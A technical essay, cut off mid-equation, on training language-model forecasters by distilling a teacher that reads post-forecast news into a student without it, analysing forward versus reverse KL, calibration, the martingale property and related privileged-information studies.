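# Training a language model to forecast by distilling what the same model predicts after reading later news

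## The method and the question it raises

Given a question about a future event and some recent news, a language model can forecast the probability of the event, often with an argument for its estimate. Developers have mostly trained models to do this using actual outcomes. Another approach uses the model's own predictions as training targets. A frozen copy, the *teacher*, answers the question with news from after the forecast date in its prompt. A trainable copy, the *student*, gets the same question without that news, and training moves its answer toward the teacher's. This may teach the student to judge early evidence better, but it may also teach it to assert with great confidence things nobody could have known on the forecast date.

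### One question, step by step

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by 30 June. (The bill is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to it.)

The developer first picks a *forecast date*, say 1 April, and the model's forecast may draw only on what had appeared by then. The date should also fall after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, when its original training data ends, because otherwise the model might already have learned the result. Cutoffs can be unclear. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) could find no official cutoff for the open Qwen3 models, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. To be safe, the researchers tested only on events after April 2025, the month the weights were released.

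*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) prints real examples of the student's prompt. Each contains the question, the prediction date, the rules for deciding the outcome, the closing date and the news available at the time. The model is instructed to accept established facts in the news, weigh experts' predictions as evidence, and be less certain where the news is thin. For the bill, the news might be that the government has a narrow majority and that the responsible committee has not set a hearing. Given this prompt, the untrained student answers 55%.

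Keeping later text out of the prompt takes some work, because publishers edit old pages and misdate new ones. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how models forecast from news, collected 17.4 million articles that a web crawler had saved between June 2024 and September 2025. The articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029, but the study ignored them and dated each article by when the crawler saved it.

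The teacher's prompt contains everything in the student's prompt plus the *later documents*, texts from after the forecast date. Suppose a search of May's newspapers returns two articles, which report that the committee approved the bill on 12 May by 14 votes to 9 and that a small coalition party is threatening to abstain in the final vote. With these articles in the prompt, the frozen model raises its forecast to 80%. The prompt does not include the result of the final vote.

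The student then receives only the April prompt, and a small update to its weights moves its forecast from 55% slightly toward the teacher's 80%. The teacher's weights don't change. The next question may concern another bill at the same stage that its committee shelved in May, so the teacher answers 10%. The two bills may have looked much alike on 1 April, in which case the updates move the student's forecast for such bills in opposite directions. Over thousands of questions, the student's forecasts should, in theory, settle near the teacher's average answer for cases that look alike beforehand.

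In symbols, let *q* be the question, *x* the early text, *z* the later documents and θ₀ the frozen weights. The teacher's answer is t = P(yes | q, x, z; θ₀). The student's is s = P(yes | q, x; θ), with θ = θ₀ at the start. A common loss for one question is

L = −t log s − (1 − t) log(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = t. The target t is a *soft target*, a probability that serves as a training label in place of a yes or no.

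### What counts as a good forecast

A forecaster has good *calibration* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Of the questions that *The Corroboration Illusion* takes from prediction platforms, 15% resolved to yes, so a model that answered 15% to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated but useless.

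For that reason, forecasters also use scores that reward them for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions; lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always answering 15% on a set like the one above scores about 0.13. If an event's true probability is r, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − r), so the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

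The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, while the log score is −4.6. At 100%, the log score would be minus infinity. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the log score as a training reward and keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 for numerical stability.

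### Two older ideas

The procedure is a case of *context distillation*: training a model to answer without some text in its prompt as it would answer with that text. Askell and colleagues introduced the term in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their text was a set of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they wanted its effect without spending prompt space on it every time. The loss was

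L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where C is the text to absorb, X is other text, p₀ is the initial model, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

This differs from training on C, as their toy example shows. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. Training it on that list instead would give it a tendency to count, but would not make it predict 64 at the start of a fresh text. Similarly, training on the May articles would make the student better at producing such articles, whereas distillation aims to reproduce the effect the articles have on an answer.

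*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned the idea into a general method in which the teacher and student start with equal weights, the teacher stays fixed, and only the prompts differ. In one experiment, the teacher was given written task instructions and scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Training raised the student's score without instructions from 9.0 to 34.7. But the instructions for a task were the same for every input, so the student could learn them once and keep using them. In forecasting, news from May about one bill does not help the student predict what will happen to the next bill.

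The second idea is *privileged information*, meaning information available during training but not when the model is used. Vapnik and Vashist named it in *A new learning paradigm* (2009), having earlier called it "hidden information". Forecasting was among its early uses. Gavrilov's reading-group slides on the 2009 paper, *SVM+* (2012), list future events as privileged information for predicting a time series. In *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015), Vapnik and Izmailov ask whether exchange rates from after a given moment could help to build a better rule for predicting, at that moment, which way the rate will go. They also give the example of predicting the outcome of surgery three weeks later, using records of complications that are available in training but not before the operation.

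They promised that learning would take fewer examples. In their theory, the error shrinks like 1/√n with the number of examples n in hard problems and like 1/n in easy ones. By their figures, a comparable guarantee takes 100,000 examples in a hard problem and 320 in an easy one. A good teacher moves a problem closer to the easy kind. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) connected this work to distillation. In its scheme, a teacher learns from the privileged input and produces soft labels. A student without that input then trains on a mixture of soft labels and true outcomes, with a weight λ on the soft labels. The forecasting method corresponds to λ = 1, where the student trains only on soft labels, and its teacher is the existing model with no further training for the task.

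One assumption does not carry over, though. In Vapnik and Izmailov's running example the privileged information is a pathologist's report on a biopsy image, and they remark that a rule built on reports cannot beat the best possible rule built on images, since all the information originates in the image. The May articles do not restate the April evidence. They report new events. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Future*, who train recommendation systems with a teacher that has access to a user's later clicks, measure the teacher's advantage as the uncertainty that the later data removes. In the notation above it is

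I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z) ≥ 0,

where y is the outcome and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Some of the teacher's confidence, they argue, rests on patterns that the student could also have found in the early data. The rest has support only in the later data, and a student that copies it anyway is claiming a certainty it has no grounds for.

### Why the method is attractive

Some checks on a forecaster work immediately, such as whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known. Chandak and colleagues say that waiting for events to resolve is too slow a feedback loop for training. A teacher that has read the May news can supply a training target for the bill on 1 June, a month before the deadline. For a question about 2030, it can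 supply one years ahead.

For old questions, whose outcomes are already known, this advantage disappears. A soft target may still help there. Chandak and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer half the time. A bill that had an even chance of passing but failed is simply labeled "no", whereas a teacher with good intermediate evidence can give a probability that reflects how close it was.

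The method also needs no hand-labeled data. Language models can already write the questions, and Chandak and colleagues used them to generate and filter about 52,000 training questions from about 248,000 news articles. Nor does the method need a stronger model as the teacher. The student starts from the teacher's weights, so the teacher's only advantage is the later news it has read, which Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "information asymmetry" in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* The student therefore does not pick up another model's quirks, such as long-windedness or a readiness to refuse.

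The method inherits the model's mistakes in handling news. This is a limit, since in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) a longer run of news updates did not consistently improve forecasts over the latest update alone.

### Choices that change the result

The developer has to decide how late the documents should be. Articles from 2 April would barely change the teacher's forecast, so the student would have little to learn. Articles from July would report the result of the vote, so the teacher would answer close to 0% or 100%, and the student would in effect be trained on the outcome. *SD-Search* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions with the help of a search engine. If the teacher's prompt labels an earlier attempt "correct", the teacher tends to favor the search terms used in that attempt, and if the label is "incorrect", it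 shifts probability away from them. A teacher given articles from July would likewise favor or reject an April forecast according to the outcome, however sensible the forecast had been.

Giving the teacher more information also does not always make it a better teacher. Tian and colleagues varied what the teacher received while training on competition mathematics. With their two larger models (4 and 8 billion parameters), the best of several short, abstract hints beat the full worked solution by 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points, and the final answer alone did about as well as the full solution. Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, trained a model on multi-step financial calculations, using a teacher that was given a written critique of the student's first error. Accuracy rose by 3.03 points with the critique and by 3.36 when they replaced it with an uninformative remark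 ("Your mistake is conceptual"). Most of the gain evidently came from where in the solution the training was applied. A forecasting experiment would have to rule out a similar effect before attributing its gains to the later news.

The teacher can give a bare number or a written argument that ends with the number. Snell and colleagues' recipe includes an "answer extractor" that discards the reasoning and keeps the final answer. Without such a filter, the student is also trained to write sentences like "the committee approved the bill on 12 May". Researchers have tried to prevent this by instructing the teacher. The teacher prompts in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) mark the extra section as "privileged, do not reveal", and Yu and Gorlla tell their teacher to apply the correction silently. Such an instruction can keep the 12 May vote out of the text, but the teacher may still argue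 for a conclusion that only the vote would justify.

A related option is *on-policy distillation*, in which the teacher scores text that the student has written. The teacher's probabilities for each word reflect the committee vote, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them, even though the student never has to copy a sentence about the vote.

The loss can be *forward KL* or *reverse KL*, which both measure how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. With many teachers at once, minimising forward KL gives the teachers' average, while reverse KL favours the most certain of them. Yu and Gorlla describe the choice as contested and use reverse KL. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives its method with reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best in practice. Its teacher's weights are a moving average of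 the student's. Yu and Gorlla replace the teacher with a fresh frozen copy of the student after each pass through the data, and Tian and colleagues keep the original weights throughout. A teacher updated from the student may pass on facts that the student has memorised, which a permanently frozen teacher cannot do.

Last, the developer chooses how often to repeat each question in training. A student trained on the same bill twenty times can memorize "this bill, 80%" without learning anything about bills in general. Using more varied questions reduces this risk, which is partly why Chandak and colleagues kept at most one question per news article.

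### Calibrated uncertainty or confident recall

In the good case, the trained student might answer the April prompt like this: "45%. The government has the votes, but only just, and the committee has not set a hearing. Bills at this stage often slip past the summer." The number reflects how such bills tend to fare, and the argument uses only information that was available on 1 April.

In the bad case, the answer might be, "96%. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 9 on 12 May, and the coalition has settled its quarrel." This is *recall*, answering from a fact stored in the weights during training instead of inferring from what was known at the forecast date. Ordinary models also recall. Asked today who would win the 2022 football World Cup, a model names Argentina with near-certainty, and *Hindcast* (2026) traces that certainty to post-tournament reports in the training data.

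A student that recalls an outcome might state 96% and support it with a plausible argument using only what was known in April. A reader could not tell from that one answer whether the student was recalling or forecasting. Questions from a later period are a better test because the student cannot recall news that never entered its training. If it had only memorised its targets, it would gain nothing on these questions and could do worse than before. Having learned that answers tend to be certain and to mention committee votes, it might invent a vote, and each 96% forecast for a bill that fails incurs a Brier penalty of 0.92.

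### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment using exactly this procedure on news questions. The most similar work is a system for predicting whether announced company mergers will go through. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) generated forecasts with hindsight for 1,244 past deals, usually at more than one date per deal. They trained a model on these forecasts and tested it on 404 later deals. On a Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal weight, the system scored 0.151, better than the 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices. Without the hindsight, its score was 0.032 worse.

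Recall is unlikely to explain the gain, because the test deals came after the training deals. But the hindsight included each deal's actual outcome. The result supports training on hindsight in general, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from later documents alone.

Some other papers are less similar to this method than their titles suggest. Yu and Gorlla's paper has "hindsight" and "financial" in its title, but its tasks are calculations with a fixed answer. In *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher receives later video frames, while the student, which controls a robot, receives only the present frame. *ForecastCompass* (2026) draws lessons from real forecasting questions after they resolve, but it stores the lessons in a memory that the model consults and leaves the weights unchanged.

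Any answer therefore has to come from theory and from experiments that share part of the procedure. Outside language models, *Using time-series privileged information for provably efficient learning of prediction models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2022) studied training data from between the prediction date and the outcome, the period in which the May articles fall. Shenfeld and colleagues applied the same kind of training to articles about natural disasters of 2025, but with the opposite aim of making the model remember the facts. Chandak and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* used actual forecasting questions, but rewarded their models based on real outcomes.

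*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), another study of training on outcomes, includes a control that would suit the missing experiment. A second version of each model trained on randomised outcomes, so it received the same news but had no true results to learn from. The equivalent for the bill would be a second student whose teacher receives May articles about a different bill. If that student improved as much as the first, the later news about the original bill would not be the reason.

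## What a student learns in theory from a teacher that knows more

We can return to the bill example with simpler invented numbers. Of the bills that look like this one on 1 April, 70% get favourable news in May, when the committee approves the bill and the small coalition party promises its votes. The teacher reads this news and gives these bills a 99% chance of passing. The other 30% get unfavourable news, such as the committee shelving the bill, and the teacher gives them a 10% chance. The student sees only the April prompt, so it cannot tell the two groups apart and has to give every such bill the same forecast.

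With the most common losses, the student learns the average of the teacher's forecasts, 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.723. If the teacher is calibrated, this is also the correct probability on 1 April. A student can therefore learn from a nearly certain teacher without becoming nearly certain itself. But the result depends on the loss, whether the student imitates a probability or a whole text, and how the developer chooses the questions and documents.

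### Why the student settles on the average

Let x now stand for everything the student sees, the question as well as the early text, and let m = E[t | x] be the teacher's average forecast over the later documents that might follow x. If the loss is the squared difference between the two forecasts, its average is

E[(s − t)² | x] = (s − m)² + Var(t | x).

The student has no influence on the variance term, so the best it can do is s = m.

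The cross-entropy loss introduced earlier, −t log s − (1 − t) log(1 − s), gives the same answer for a different reason. It is linear in t, so averaging it over the possible documents just replaces t with m:

E[L | x] = −m log s − (1 − m) log(1 − s).

This is the loss the student would have with a teacher that always forecast m, and it is smallest at s = m. Forward KL equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the teacher's forecast. Training the student doesn't change that entropy, so forward KL is also smallest at s = m.

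The individual updates show how this happens. A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the gradient of forward KL with respect to each logit, which is the student's probability minus the teacher's. When the student is at 55%, a bill with favourable news pushes the forecast up with a gradient of size 0.44, and a bill with unfavourable news pushes it down with one of size 0.45. Favourable news is more common, so the forecast rises. At 72.3%, the upward push has shrunk to 0.267 and the downward push has grown to 0.623. Weighted by how often each kind of news occurs, both come to 0.187, so the forecast stops moving.

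Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the forward-KL result for any set of possible answers and any text that only the teacher sees. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove the version for squared error. Hossain and colleagues also show that some loss always remains, equal to the mutual information between the teacher's answer and the hidden text, which measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. For the bill, this is 0.453, the difference between the best student's entropy of 0.590 and the teacher's average entropy of 0.137. In this theory, the student therefore ends up less certain than its teacher.

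The teacher's prompt differs from the student's in form as well as content, so a developer cannot attribute all the leftover loss to what the later news reveals. In mathematics training with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Hossain and colleagues attributed 55.0% of the gap between teacher and student to the prompt template and 29.6% to the content of the reference solution.

### Why the average is the right forecast

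Let y be 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. If the teacher's forecast is the true probability given everything in its prompt, then t = P(y = 1 | x, z), and the law of total expectation gives

E[t | x] = E[ P(y = 1 | x, z) | x ] = P(y = 1 | x).

Out of 1,000 such bills, 700 get favourable news, and 693 of those pass. The other 300 get unfavourable news, and 30 of those pass. In total, 723 bills pass.

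The same equation can serve as a rule for a single forecaster over time. Under this rule, called the *martingale property*, today's probability should equal the probability the forecaster expects to hold later. Goldstein, in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983), and van Fraassen, in *Belief and the Will* (1984), proposed closely related rules as requirements of rationality. "Prevision" is a statistical term for an expectation, and van Fraassen called his rule the reflection principle.

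Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, retrace an argument for the rule that does not require the forecaster to update by Bayes' theorem. It starts from the modest assumption that if you are sure you will prefer one bet to another at a later date, you should not prefer the other one now. At the later date, you will expect your forecast t of y to have a lower squared error than t + b, for any nonzero constant b. You know this in advance, so you must already expect t to do at least as well as t + b. Today's expected squared error of t + b is lowest at b = E[y − t], so E[y − t] must be zero, which means today's expectation of y equals today's expectation of t.

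Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic*, proved that a bookmaker who quotes odds before and after an observation can avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when the quotes satisfy a general form of the law of total probability. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays £1 if the bill passes. The price is 60p today, and it will be 99p after favourable news and 10p after unfavourable news. The bookmaker also sells tickets on unfavourable news at 30p per £1. A customer buys one ticket on the bill and enough tickets on the news to collect 89p if it is unfavourable, for a total of 86.7p. If the news is favourable, the customer sells the first ticket back for 99p, and if it is unfavourable, the customer sells that ticket back for 10p and collects the 89p, which also makes 99p. Either way the bookmaker loses 12.3p, the gap between today's price and the average later price.

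The student starts as a copy of the teacher, but even if the model already obeys the martingale property, the student can still learn how often each kind of news arrives. Suppose the model forecasts 55% before reading the news, and would move to 99% after favourable news or 10% after unfavourable news. Its 55% forecast implies that it expects favourable news about half the time. If favourable news actually arrives 70% of the time, training on real later documents corrects that expectation. A model that obeyed the martingale property and also had the right expectations about the news would gain nothing.

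Real models are not fully coherent either. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers added no outside information, so the average probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead, they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Rereading its own answers differs from reading news, but the result shows that a developer can't assume the martingale property holds.

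The property also fixes only the average of the later forecasts, so upward and downward moves don't have to be equally common. When a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, each quiet week often lowers the probability a little, and on rare occasions the event happens and the probability jumps. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains long one-way runs in good forecasts in this way. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of falling by December. A week later the teacher's forecast might be 9% in 90 cases out of 91 and 100% in the remaining one, which averages to exactly 10%. A developer who saw the teacher forecast lower than the student on almost every question might wrongly suspect a bias.

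### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL swaps the roles of student and teacher in the formula. For a yes-or-no question its average over the later documents is

s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s) − s E[log t | x] − (1 − s) E[log(1 − t) | x].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log( s / (1 − s) ) = E[ log( t / (1 − t) ) | x ],

so the student learns the average of the teacher's log-odds instead of the average of its probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, prove the general form. With any number of possible answers, the target is the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which discusses ways of combining forecasts, describes the equivalence of the two views.

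For the bill, 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.60 and 10% to −2.20. The weighted average is 2.56, which converts back to 92.8%. If 72.3% of such bills pass, a forecast of 92.8% has an expected Brier score of 0.242, against 0.200 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for always answering 50%. On the log score, the 92.8% forecast does worse than answering 50%, at −0.78 against −0.69.

The reverse-KL forecast is also very sensitive to small changes in the teacher's forecast near certainty. If favourable news took the teacher to 99.9% instead of 99%, the average forecast would rise only from 72.3% to 72.9%, but the reverse-KL forecast would rise to 98.5%. Reverse KL can also move the student towards the teacher's less common forecast if that forecast is more certain. Suppose the news leaves the teacher at 40% in 70% of cases and takes it to 99% in the other 30%. The average forecast is 57.7%, but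 the student learns 74.9%.

Averaging log-odds is a well-regarded way to combine experts' forecasts. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) lists its attractive theoretical properties, along with its sharper results and its sensitivity to probabilities near zero. When experts have separate evidence about the same bill, that evidence can add up to more certainty than any one of them has. The two May forecasts, however, come from alternative futures, one in which the committee approved the bill and one in which it didn't, so evidence from one cannot strengthen evidence from the other.

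Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two losses produce nearly the same updates when the student starts close to its teacher and can match it, so the choice of loss may hardly matter in ordinary distillation. It matters in forecasting because the student can't match a teacher whose answer depends on documents the student never sees. The more those documents change the teacher's forecast, the more the choice matters.

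Another proven result for forward KL holds even if the network is too small to learn every average. Once training has settled, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining KL loss. So a student that fits its teacher badly is too uncertain on average, not too confident. The guarantee covers only the training data, and the student can still be too confident on individual questions.

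Zucchet and Linderman's experiments mostly agree with this picture. In the first, they trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate larger ones on mathematics. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. The choice of KL had two to three times as much effect as who wrote the text. In the second experiment, on chemistry questions, the teacher was the same model with extra feedback in its prompt, and its weights followed the student's. Reverse KL made the entropy collapse, because as the student grew more certain, so did the teacher it was imitating. Freezing the teacher permanently breaks that loop, but it would still lead the student to 92.8% on the bill. Zucchet and Linderman also point out that Shenfeld and colleagues use reverse KL in their derivation but forward KL in their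 code.

### Distilling a whole argument

So far, the forecast has been the probability the model assigns to the word "yes". Many forecasting models instead write an argument and then state a number. For these models, training averages the probabilities of whole texts, but not the numbers stated in them.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) writes out the loss for both versions of context distillation. When the teacher writes the training text w, the loss is, apart from a division by the length of the text,

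L = E[ Σᵢ D_KL( teacher(· | x, z, w₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ student(· | x, w₍<ᵢ₎) ) ],

where w₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before the i-th word. Added up over all the words, this is the forward KL between whole texts, so the averaging result applies again:

P(w | x; student) = E[ P(w | x, z; teacher) | x ].

The best student writes each text as often as the teacher would, averaged over the possible news. In 70% of its answers, it writes that the committee has approved the bill and gives a forecast of 99%; in the other 30%, it writes that the committee has shelved the bill and gives 10%. These forecasts average 72.3%, but a user who asks only once gets either 99% or 10%, with one possible committee decision stated as fact.

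The student's first sentence about the committee determines the rest of its text. In the training data, texts that mention approval nearly always end with 99%, so once the student has written such a sentence, 99% is the right continuation. The student can't learn from the teacher's texts how to weigh the two possible outcomes, because the teacher has read about only one of them each time.

If 72.3% of such bills pass, and the student answers 99% seven times in ten and 10% the other three, its expected Brier score is 0.367. This is the weighted average of 0.272 for the 99% answer and 0.588 for the 10% answer. It is much worse than the 0.200 for always answering 72.3%, and also worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The difference of 0.166 between 0.367 and 0.200, before rounding, is the variance of the student's stated number. Leaving out the argument does not help if the student still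 writes its forecast in digits, because it will still give the two answers at the same rates.

Asking several times and averaging the answers helps. The average of k independent answers has an expected Brier score of 0.200 + 0.166/k, or 0.217 for ten answers. The answers must be random samples, because a model set to give its most probable answer will give 99% every time. Another remedy is to drop the text before training, as Snell and colleagues' answer extractor does, and to train the student's probability of "yes" to match the teacher's probability.

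In on-policy distillation the loss has the same formula, but the student now generates the text w. The student hasn't seen the May articles, so a sentence it writes about the committee carries no information about them. Suppose the student writes that the committee approved the bill, but the teacher's articles report that the committee shelved it. If the teacher relies on its articles, it will still favour "10%", and the student learns to put either number after either story. If the teacher follows the student's text instead, its number will match the invented vote. Under forward KL, neither case trains the student to write 72%.

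Reverse KL makes invented facts rarer. Suppose a teacher with favourable news would mention the approval at a certain point with probability 0.5, and a teacher with unfavourable news with probability 0.0001. A forward-KL student would mention it 35% of the time and a reverse-KL student only 6% of the time. As Wang and colleagues note, the geometric mean gives high probability only to words that are probable under all the documents. Reverse KL favours the more certain teacher here, just as it did when it pushed the yes-or-no forecast to 92.8%. So a student trained with reverse KL might rarely mention events reported only in the later news and still make forecasts that are far too confident.

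### How much noise the later documents remove

A teacher with later news should provide better training targets than the bare outcome. How much better depends on how late the news is. For a calibrated teacher, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

Var(y | x) = Var(t | x) + E[ t(1 − t) | x ].

The first term is the variance of the teacher's forecast, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the teacher reads the news. For the bill, 0.200 = 0.166 + 0.034.

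When a student trains on outcomes, its targets are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.200. If it trains on the teacher's forecasts instead, its targets are 99% or 10%, with a variance of 0.166. The improvement is small because by May the teacher's forecasts are close to the outcomes and vary nearly as much.

Suppose the developer uses documents from mid-April instead. With probability 0.7, the committee sets a hearing date and the teacher moves to 80%. Otherwise, the teacher moves to 54.3%. The average is still 72.3%, but the noise is far smaller.

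| | May documents | Mid-April documents |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's forecast | 99% or 10% | 80% or 54.3% |
| Forecast learned with forward KL | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Forecast learned with reverse KL | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| Variance of the training target | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Uncertainty the teacher has left | 0.034 | 0.186 |
| Expected Brier score of one sampled written answer | 0.367 | 0.214 |

The variance determines how many similar questions the student needs. Estimating the average with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 80 questions with real outcomes, 67 with a teacher that has read the May documents, and 6 with a teacher that has read the mid-April documents. Using earlier documents also nearly eliminates the difference between the two losses and prevents most of the damage from distilling written answers.

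However, the less the documents reveal, the more the target depends on the teacher's own judgement. A teacher given a report of the final vote only has to interpret it, but one given a hearing date has to estimate what hearing dates usually lead to, and the student learns any mistake in that estimate. With no later documents, the teacher produces targets with no noise, but they are just the student's original 55%.

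The economics paper *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses a version of this split. It compares how far a person's beliefs move as news arrives with how much uncertainty the news removes. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. When the May news takes the forecast from 72.3% to 99% or 10%, the average squared movement is 0.166, and uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.200 to an average of 0.034. The paper turns this equality into a statistical test, which could reveal some kinds of overreaction in a teacher that reads articles one after another, before anyone knows the outcomes.

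### What the result depends on

The averaging result gives correct forecasts only if the teacher is calibrated, no one selected the material by outcome, the loss averages probabilities, and the student can't tell which later history belongs to which question.

An uncalibrated teacher passes on its average error. Suppose that 70% of bills get favourable news and 90% of those pass, while only 10% of the bills with unfavourable news pass. The true rate for all the bills is then 66%. If the teacher gives 99% to the bills with favourable news and the correct 10% to the others, the student learns 72.3%. If the teacher instead gives 1% to the bills with unfavourable news, the student learns 69.6%, which is closer to the truth because the two errors partly cancel.

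A teacher that is calibrated over all questions together can still teach the student wrong probabilities. Suppose half the questions are about bills and half are about elections, and the teacher gives 80% to each one. If the event happens for 90% of the bills and 70% of the elections, the teacher is calibrated on the whole set. But the student learns 80% for both kinds of question, even though it can tell them apart.

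Troffaes and Goldstein similarly regard their principle as advice for suitable cases, not a basic law of rationality, because people may expect to forget things or to judge worse later. For example, someone who expects to feel sure of driving safely after ten drinks has no reason to feel surer of it now. Likewise, a developer should average a model's later forecasts only if the model interprets later news well, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

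A developer can easily select questions by outcome without meaning to. To keep results out of the teacher's prompt, they might drop every question whose May articles already report the final vote. But this removes the bills that passed early, which are favourable cases. If half of the bills with favourable news are dropped, the average over all the remaining bills is 58%, and the student learns to underrate a kind of bill that passes 72% of the time. It would be safer to keep those questions and remove only the articles that give the result, though even this hides some good news from the teacher. The opposite error occurs if a developer keeps only the bills with favourable news, in which case the student would learn 99%.

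A loss can fail to train the student toward the average of the teacher's forecasts, even when its name suggests that it does. Absolute error, |s − t|, leads to the median instead of the mean, and for the bill the median is 99%. Some distillation code uses forward KL but caps each word's contribution to stabilise training. Hossain and colleagues prove that a capped word loses the teacher's upward pull and that its gradient changes sign. With the 0.05 cap they studied and the student at 72.3%, the word "yes" from a teacher at 99% would contribute 0.31, which exceeds the cap. Only the teacher's 1% for "no" would still count, so the update would lower the student's forecast.

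The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the theory averages over many ways May could have gone, but only one of them happened. In practice, the student averages over different bills that looked similar in April. If it can recognise a bill by name and sees it often enough, it can reach a lower training loss by memorising the teacher's prediction for each bill, such as 99% for one and 10% for another. The formula still holds, but the April prompt now identifies the later news, so the student no longer averages over different outcomes.

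Even a student that memorises nothing can learn the wrong probabilities if its training questions all come from one period. Suppose all the training bills come from a single spring in which the government unexpectedly fell. Nearly all the May news is bad, so the teacher gives almost every bill 10%, and the student learns to predict that bills of this kind rarely pass. Another thousand bills from the same spring would not correct this, because the government's fall decided their outcomes too. The teacher's average forecast can approach the true probability only if the questions come from many periods and concern events that do not all depend on the same piece of news.

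## Prediction studies outside language models in which the teacher sees later data

Several groups have trained student models on the predictions of teacher models that see later data. These models predict pollution, illness, seizures and purchases from numbers rather than news, and none is a language model. Because the data are numerical, outcomes are plentiful and experiments take few resources. The idea is still new in forecasting. The survey *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (2026) lists a teacher that sees the complete series among promising research directions.

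### Measurements between the forecast and the outcome

Suppose a doctor wants to use a patient's first examination to predict their score on a test of mental function four years later. The training records also contain follow-up visits after one, two and three years, which the doctor won't have for a new patient. Karlsson and colleagues study when using these visits in training improves the prediction.

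The standard method, ordinary least squares, ignores the follow-ups. It finds the linear formula from the first examination x₁ to the final score y that has the smallest squared error. Karlsson and colleagues instead fit a chain of formulas, from x₁ to the next visit x₂, from x₂ to x₃, and so on, with a last one from the final visit x_T to y. For a new patient the doctor knows only x₁, so the method multiplies the links together:

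θ̂ = Â₁ Â₂ ⋯ Â_{T−1} β̂,

where Âₜ is the link from visit t to the next one, β̂ is the link to the outcome, and the prediction is θ̂ᵀx₁.

With a single follow-up visit, the chain is the same thing as distillation. A teacher learns to predict y from x₂ and labels every training record with its prediction, and a student learns to predict those labels from x₁. If the rows of X₁ and X₂ hold the patients' first and second visits, the student's formula is

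(X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹X₁ᵀ(X₂β̂) = Â₁β̂,

which is exactly the chain. Results about the chain therefore also cover a student that trains only on soft targets from a teacher with later data, at least in this simple case.

Karlsson and colleagues prove that the chain is never worse than least squares on average, provided that each visit depends linearly on the one before, that earlier visits matter only through the latest one, and that the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction. The expected squared errors (MSE) of the two estimates then satisfy

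MSE(θ̂_chain) = MSE(θ̂_OLS) − E[ Var(θ̂_OLS | θ̂_chain) ],

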